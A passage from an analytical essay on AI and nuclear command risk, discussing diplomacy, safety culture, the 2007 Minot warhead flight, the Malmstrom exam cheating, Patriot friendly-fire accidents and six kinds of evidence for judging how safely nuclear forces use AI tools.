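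Many agreements seem to depend on political relations. Russia suspended New START during its confrontation with the West over Ukraine. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Some agreements have lasted after relations worsened, so agreements don't only reflect good relations. The 1972 naval agreement survived the early 1980s, and Lehman's comment suggests it was still preventing incidents then. The missile notices survived Russia's suspension of New START. These agreements had modest aims, both sides benefited from them, and military staff could carry them out without their leaders having to trust each other.

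Fear, as well as good relations, can lead states to sign agreements. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the naval agreement followed years of near misses. Agreements on AI may also have to wait for a frightening accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that AI mistakes will keep killing people until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider. He wants governments to work out beforehand how an AI error could start or worsen a war.

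The claim that diplomacy matters more than technology compares a remedy with a cause. A phone call might be the best way to stop a launch after a faulty chip produces a false warning, but the chip would still have caused the danger. Likewise, even if talks between Washington and Beijing proved to be the best protection against AI-related escalation, AI could still have added substantially to the risk.

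Diplomacy also depends on technology, because a hotline is less useful if AI helps armed forces attack faster than leaders can reply. An agreement that slowed the first days of a war could make every other diplomatic tool more effective, but none of the human-control pledges does this.

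## What would evidence on safety culture show?

Like diplomacy, the everyday conduct of the people who handle the weapons and watch the warning screens can keep a technical fault from turning into a launch. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine whether an organisation reports errors, learns from them and puts safety ahead of schedule or image. Pranay Vaddi, the former US arms control official, thinks safety culture has already made nuclear false alarms and accidents much less likely. If he is right, it might also contain the errors AI introduces into nuclear command.

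The term "safety culture" comes from civil nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on a meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident. People then used it loosely, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). An organisation has a safety culture if the attitudes of its staff and the way it is run make safety an overriding priority, so that each safety issue gets the attention it deserves.

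Attitudes are hard to observe, and the group expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore listed outward signs, including whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker way exists, whether they report errors that had no apparent consequences, and how long safety systems stay out of service. The group also wanted managers to treat errors mainly as a source of experience, and to avoid punishing people in ways that encourage them to hide mistakes.

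The idea of safety culture doesn't transfer perfectly from reactors to weapons. A reactor operator can shut the reactor down when something looks wrong, and the loss is mostly financial. A nuclear force has to be ready to fire on a valid order and must never fire without one, so its commanders cannot simply put safety first.

### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can fail or mislead.

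Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested this theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases is a bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 with four hydrogen bombs on board. The crew had been circling there so that, if the base went silent, they could tell headquarters whether its warning radar was still standing. The patrol was meant to prevent false alarms, but a nuclear explosion in the crash could have caused one, because headquarters might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as it would have in a Soviet attack.

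High-reliability theorists study organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. They say these organisations prevent accidents by training constantly, duplicating important checks and encouraging even junior staff to report problems. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers as examples. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, calls the attitude of such organisations "intelligent wariness".

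The two schools disagree sharply about duplicate checks. Suppose four crews check a weapon in turn and each misses an error one time in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it one time in 100 million. But people may check less carefully when they know that others have checked or will check. If each later crew has a 50 percent chance of missing an error that the first crew missed, all four will miss it one time in 800.

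Perrow's theory implies that AI could make nuclear command more dangerous even if each new tool worked better than the one it replaced, because the tools could interact in unexpected ways. High-reliability theory implies that the danger would depend on how well the organisation trained its staff and how honestly it dealt with errors.

### Six missiles at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed missiles that its crew thought were unarmed. The bomber was supposed to carry two sets of six missiles with their warheads removed. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how four checks failed.

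1. Staff replaced one set with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for daily work.
2. The crew that opened the storage building did not properly check the missiles, and missed the warheads on the set that should have stayed behind.
3. The crew that towed the missiles to the bomber did not check them.
4. The bomber's crew chief accepted them without checking.
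5. An officer in the aircrew inspected only the harmless set, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

The armed missiles then sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours, until a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

Crews at Minot had been taking shortcuts for years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but they had begun attaching the tow vehicle before it was finished. They used to mark unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a sheet of paper instead. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to record serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover. Some staff at the bomber bases did not think "verify" meant looking at the weapon.

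Sagan's doubts about duplicate checks fit this case well, since all four failed because of the same wrong belief. Perrow's theory fits less well, because nobody was short of time and the technology behaved as expected. An ordinary check would have prevented the flight, and one at Barksdale ended the incident.

Inspections had missed the shortcuts. A nuclear readiness inspection sometimes required a base to prepare only one aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, told the Senate that the scope of the inspections was "too thin", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports.

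### From too few inspections to too many

The Air Force responded with more inspections and new commands. By April 2013 the same Defense Science Board task force, still under Welch, had concluded that the nuclear force was "professional, disciplined, committed". Burns (2014) reports in *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* that the Air Force suspended 19 launch officers at Minot that same month, and that an officer there wrote of "rot" in the missile unit.

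Less than a year later, the Air Force discovered that launch officers at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, had been cheating on their proficiency exams. It removed nine commanders, and 90 or more junior officers faced discipline. The Navy separately found that experienced sailors at a reactor training unit in Charleston had cheated on an exam for an advanced qualification.

The defence secretary then ordered two reviews. The Department of Defense said that the reviewers visited every operational nuclear base in the United States and interviewed hundreds of people. Welch again led the outside review, with the retired admiral John Harvey, and the Department of Defense (2014) received it in June. Their team found that exams meant to show whether someone could do a job had come to decide careers. A high score could also help a missile officer become an instructor, who spent two shifts a month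 underground instead of eight.

Welch and Harvey thought the inspections introduced after 2007 had made matters worse. One person's mistake could make a whole missile wing or submarine fail an inspection, so commanders put preparing for inspectors ahead of the work itself. Leaders demanded perfection even in trivial tasks and added rules after every failure. The reviewers concluded that "micro-perfection generates macro-risk". Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* shows that the board had already recommended fewer inspections about three and a half years after the Minot flight.

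The reviews of 2014 led to 175 recommendations. Seven years later the Pentagon was still making progress on them, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. An earlier GAO audit found that the services had reduced the paperwork in the programme that decides who is fit to work with nuclear weapons. But completing a recommendation does not prove that anyone's habits have changed, and GAO also listed reasons why the military's staff surveys are a poor guide to morale.

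After the Minot flight, the defence secretary asked another task force, under James Schlesinger, to examine how the military controlled its weapons and to strengthen belief in the American deterrent. *The Minot Investigations*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises the task force's work as advocacy for nuclear forces. People who value the nuclear mission may be right that neglect caused the shortcuts, but that diagnosis also supports their case for more money and attention.

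### How much outsiders can see

The American record looks bad partly because the United States publishes so much of it, but most of what it publishes today reveals little about safety culture. In May 2026 inspectors spent a week testing the nuclear readiness of the tanker aircraft at a Kansas base. *McConnell completes Nuclear Operational Readiness Inspection* (EIN Presswire, 2026) lists what they examined, including maintenance, security and documentation, but gives no grade or findings.

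A simple count of incidents would also be misleading. In August 2026, a missile base in Wyoming stopped using its test kits for Minuteman communications after traces of toxic chemicals turned up on them (Stassis, 2026, *Contamination prompts Wyoming air base to halt Minuteman III communications testers*). The chemicals are a health hazard for the staff, but we learn almost nothing from them about the chance of a nuclear accident.

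Britain publishes counts of nuclear safety events at its submarine bases, graded by severity, mainly in ministers' answers to Parliament. In 2025 a minister disclosed an event in the most serious category at Faslane, the base for Britain's missile submarines, without explaining what happened. Submarines have reactors as well as missiles, so the events counted may not involve weapons.

Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea publish far less about accidents. The world learned of India's accidental missile launch in 2022 because the missile came down in Pakistan. If it had landed in an empty part of India, the government might never have disclosed the launch. A state that has published no accidents may have an excellent safety culture, or it may be keeping its accidents secret.

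### Has safety culture made accidents and false alarms rarer?

On ChinaTalk, Vaddi was responding to worries raised by Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, a history of American nuclear accidents. Its main story is a 1980 explosion that destroyed a Titan II missile in its silo in Arkansas and threw the warhead clear. Vaddi said the United States would no longer have the kinds of accidents and false alarms that Schlosser described, though he did not call them impossible.

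Vaddi's case is strong for accidental explosions. The United States has retired its liquid-fuelled missiles and now uses sensitive explosives in far fewer warheads. But these are mainly engineering changes, and good engineering can hide bad habits for years. At Minot, safer weapons helped keep a serious failure of safety culture from becoming a disaster. Vaddi, who was speaking in a personal capacity, now works at Sandia, a laboratory that develops safety components for nuclear weapons, so he knows the subject well but also has some interest in the answer.

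His claim about false alarms is much harder to assess. Safer explosives don't prevent false missile warnings from satellites or computers. Better sensors and staff may well have made serious false alarms rarer, but NORAD no longer publishes the figures.

New NORAD figures could settle much of the question. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held six conferences about more serious signs of attack, or about 0.86 a year. If such alarms still occurred independently at that rate, the chance of ten years without one would be about 0.02 percent (e^−8.6). Ten years without one would therefore strongly support Vaddi, as long as NORAD had not changed what it counted. It would not show how much of the improvement was due to culture and how much to better equipment.

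### How Patriot crews learned to trust their machine

The best-documented example of safety culture and automation in war comes from Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a missile defence built for all-out nuclear war, in which commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot had to work lower in the atmosphere, where objects are easier to confuse with one another.

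The Army used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991 and became very confident in it. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that this was dangerous, but nobody acted on the warning.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The system had classified the first, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radars. Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready.

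The second accident happened because of how this check worked:

1. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare. He did not know, or did not remember, that the units under him were in automatic mode.
3. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired.
4. The interceptor looked for the missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it.

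An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them to do.

Hawley blames training above all. Crews practised "rote drills" until they could pass, but had little practice with cases where the machine was wrong. They could therefore handle expected problems but not strange ones, and the software has the same weakness. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, although officials could still claim that a human was in control if there was "a warm body" at the console.

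This is a serious problem for the human-control pledges. The launchers that shot down the F-18 fired only after a person gave the order. A requirement for human approval in nuclear command could fail in the same way if the approving officer did not know what the software would do afterwards.

Distrust also weakened missile defence. After the second accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Units often have too little time to ask when a missile is incoming, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war.

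The Army later taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question it. But training did not become much longer, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He had predicted the problem, so he had a reason to see the accidents as proof, but his account of the rote drills agrees with that of the Army's board.

Patriot is only a partial guide to nuclear command, because its crews could fire within moments, while a nuclear warning passes through several teams before it reaches a president. Nuclear warning officers have a job more like that of Patriot crews, since they watch a usually reliable machine for years and may have only minutes to notice that it is wrong. Political tension can make the error harder to notice. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, examines the Patriot accidents and three cases in which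 air defences destroyed airliners. In one, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American troops and while it was expecting retaliation.

### Six kinds of evidence about AI

Governments could collect six kinds of evidence about how safely their nuclear forces use AI.

| Evidence | Finding that would lower the estimate of risk | Finding that would raise it |
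|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | Many reports of small errors, few serious ones, prompt repairs | Hardly any reports, or the same error again and again |
| How often staff overrule a tool | They reject most of its errors and few of its correct answers | They accept almost everything, or reject good and bad answers alike |
| Independent testing before use | Outsiders test the tool with real crews, and a failure delays its use | Only the developer tests it, or commanders use it despite failures |
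| Drills without the tool | Crews do nearly as well as they do with it | Crews are much slower or make more mistakes, or never practise |
| Fail-safe reviews | Reviewers find weaknesses and the government fixes them | Successive reviews find the same weaknesses |
| Incidents traced to software | Few, each limited to one system, and staff catch them using separate data | One fault affects several systems, or staff act on false output |

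The rate at which staff overrule a tool does not show whether they overrule it in the right cases. Suppose that a tool gives 1,000 alerts, 20 of them wrong, and that staff reject 20. They may have rejected 18 wrong alerts and two correct ones, or two wrong alerts and 18 correct ones, and only checking each case afterwards would show which. A low rate by itself could mean that the tool is excellent or that staff have severe automation bias.

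Planting errors in exercises would show how often officers miss them. If officers caught all of 300 planted errors, testers could be about 95 percent confident that officers would miss fewer than one in 100 under the same conditions. The result might not hold under harder conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and having specialists attack the system to see how the software and the staff respond.

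Test results could also help check whether a command system meets an overall limit on risk. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that nuclear states agree on a maximum chance of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year. The idea comes from American reactor regulators, who decided in 1986 that a large release of radiation should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. To check a system against its limit, analysts would list the ways an accident could begin and multiply the chances that each safeguard failed.

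Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI tool fabricates a threat once every ten years. Other systems fail to correct it one time in 100, officers fail to catch it one time in 100, and a leader who receives it launches one time in 1,000. The chance of an accidental launch from this cause is one in 100 million a year, well within the limit. If officers come to trust the tool and miss half of its fabrications, the software is the same but the chance rises to one in 2 million a year, five times the limit.

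Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods measure human error, organisations and safety culture poorly. In the example, the number that matters most is how often officers catch an error. Under Saltini and Pan's proposal, a government would still have to write down its estimate of that number and find out whether it has any evidence for it.

Drills without the tool would show whether staff still had the skills to question it. Some drop in performance would be normal, since the tool is supposed to help, but a large drop would mean that the human check had become mostly a formality. Hawley warns that even good simulators may not prepare people for the extreme situations in which their judgement matters most.

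Fail-safe reviews look for anything that could cause nuclear weapons to be used by mistake. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, led one in the early 1990s, and the Navy later fitted coded locks to its missile submarines. Congress ordered another in 2021. A government has good reason to keep the weaknesses secret, but it could publish how many it found and how many it had fixed. A review that found nothing would be a bad sign, because systems this large nearly always have faults.

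Incidents traced to software would be the most direct evidence about AI, but tracing them requires a thorough investigation. An inquiry might blame only human error when an officer had accepted a false output, just as the Patriot board blamed an officer for an accident that began with radar interference.

### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports depends on how many errors people make and what share they report. Suppose that staff at a base make 400 errors one year and report 10 percent, giving 40 reports. The next year they make only 200 errors but report 60 percent, giving 120. Newspapers would probably treat the threefold increase in reports as a sign of a safety crisis, even though errors had halved.

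Inspectors can estimate the share of errors that staff report. Suppose that in the second year they independently find 50 errors, 30 of which staff had already reported. Staff are apparently reporting about 60 percent of errors, so 120 reports imply about 200 errors. That total will be too low if the errors staff hide tend to be the ones inspectors miss. Automatic records of what an AI tool displayed and what the officer did next would help, because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to admit an error.

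The seriousness of the errors also matters. If reports of mislabelled equipment rose but reports of unsecured weapons did not, that would suggest people had become more willing to report minor errors. If both rose at the same rate, it would be much harder to tell whether people were reporting more of their errors or making more of them.

All of these figures depend partly on what happens to people who report errors. If a commander loses his job whenever an incident becomes public, the next commander has a reason to keep quiet. Complete leniency would also be wrong, and the IAEA's advisers accepted discipline for gross negligence and repeated failures. The cheating at Malmstrom is a warning about any measure that decides careers. If officers were promoted for overruling planted AI errors, they might share lists of those errors.

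### What good results would leave open

Good results on all six measures would be strong evidence that a state was unlikely to launch nuclear weapons because of an AI error, but much weaker evidence about whether its leaders might choose to use them.

The median expert in the survey of forecasters described earlier thought mistaken and deliberate use of nuclear weapons were about equally likely, so preventing every mistaken launch would remove roughly half of the combined risk. By the median superforecaster's estimates, it would remove about a sixth.

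The safety training that stops crews from launching without an order also teaches them to launch promptly when a valid order comes, and they cannot tell whether the president has good reasons for giving it. A strong safety culture would not have removed the dispute over Kashmir in 2025 or Russia's wish to keep Kherson in 2022. It also would not stop a government from moving its missiles because it feared a rival's AI, although it would make an accident less likely while they were on the road.
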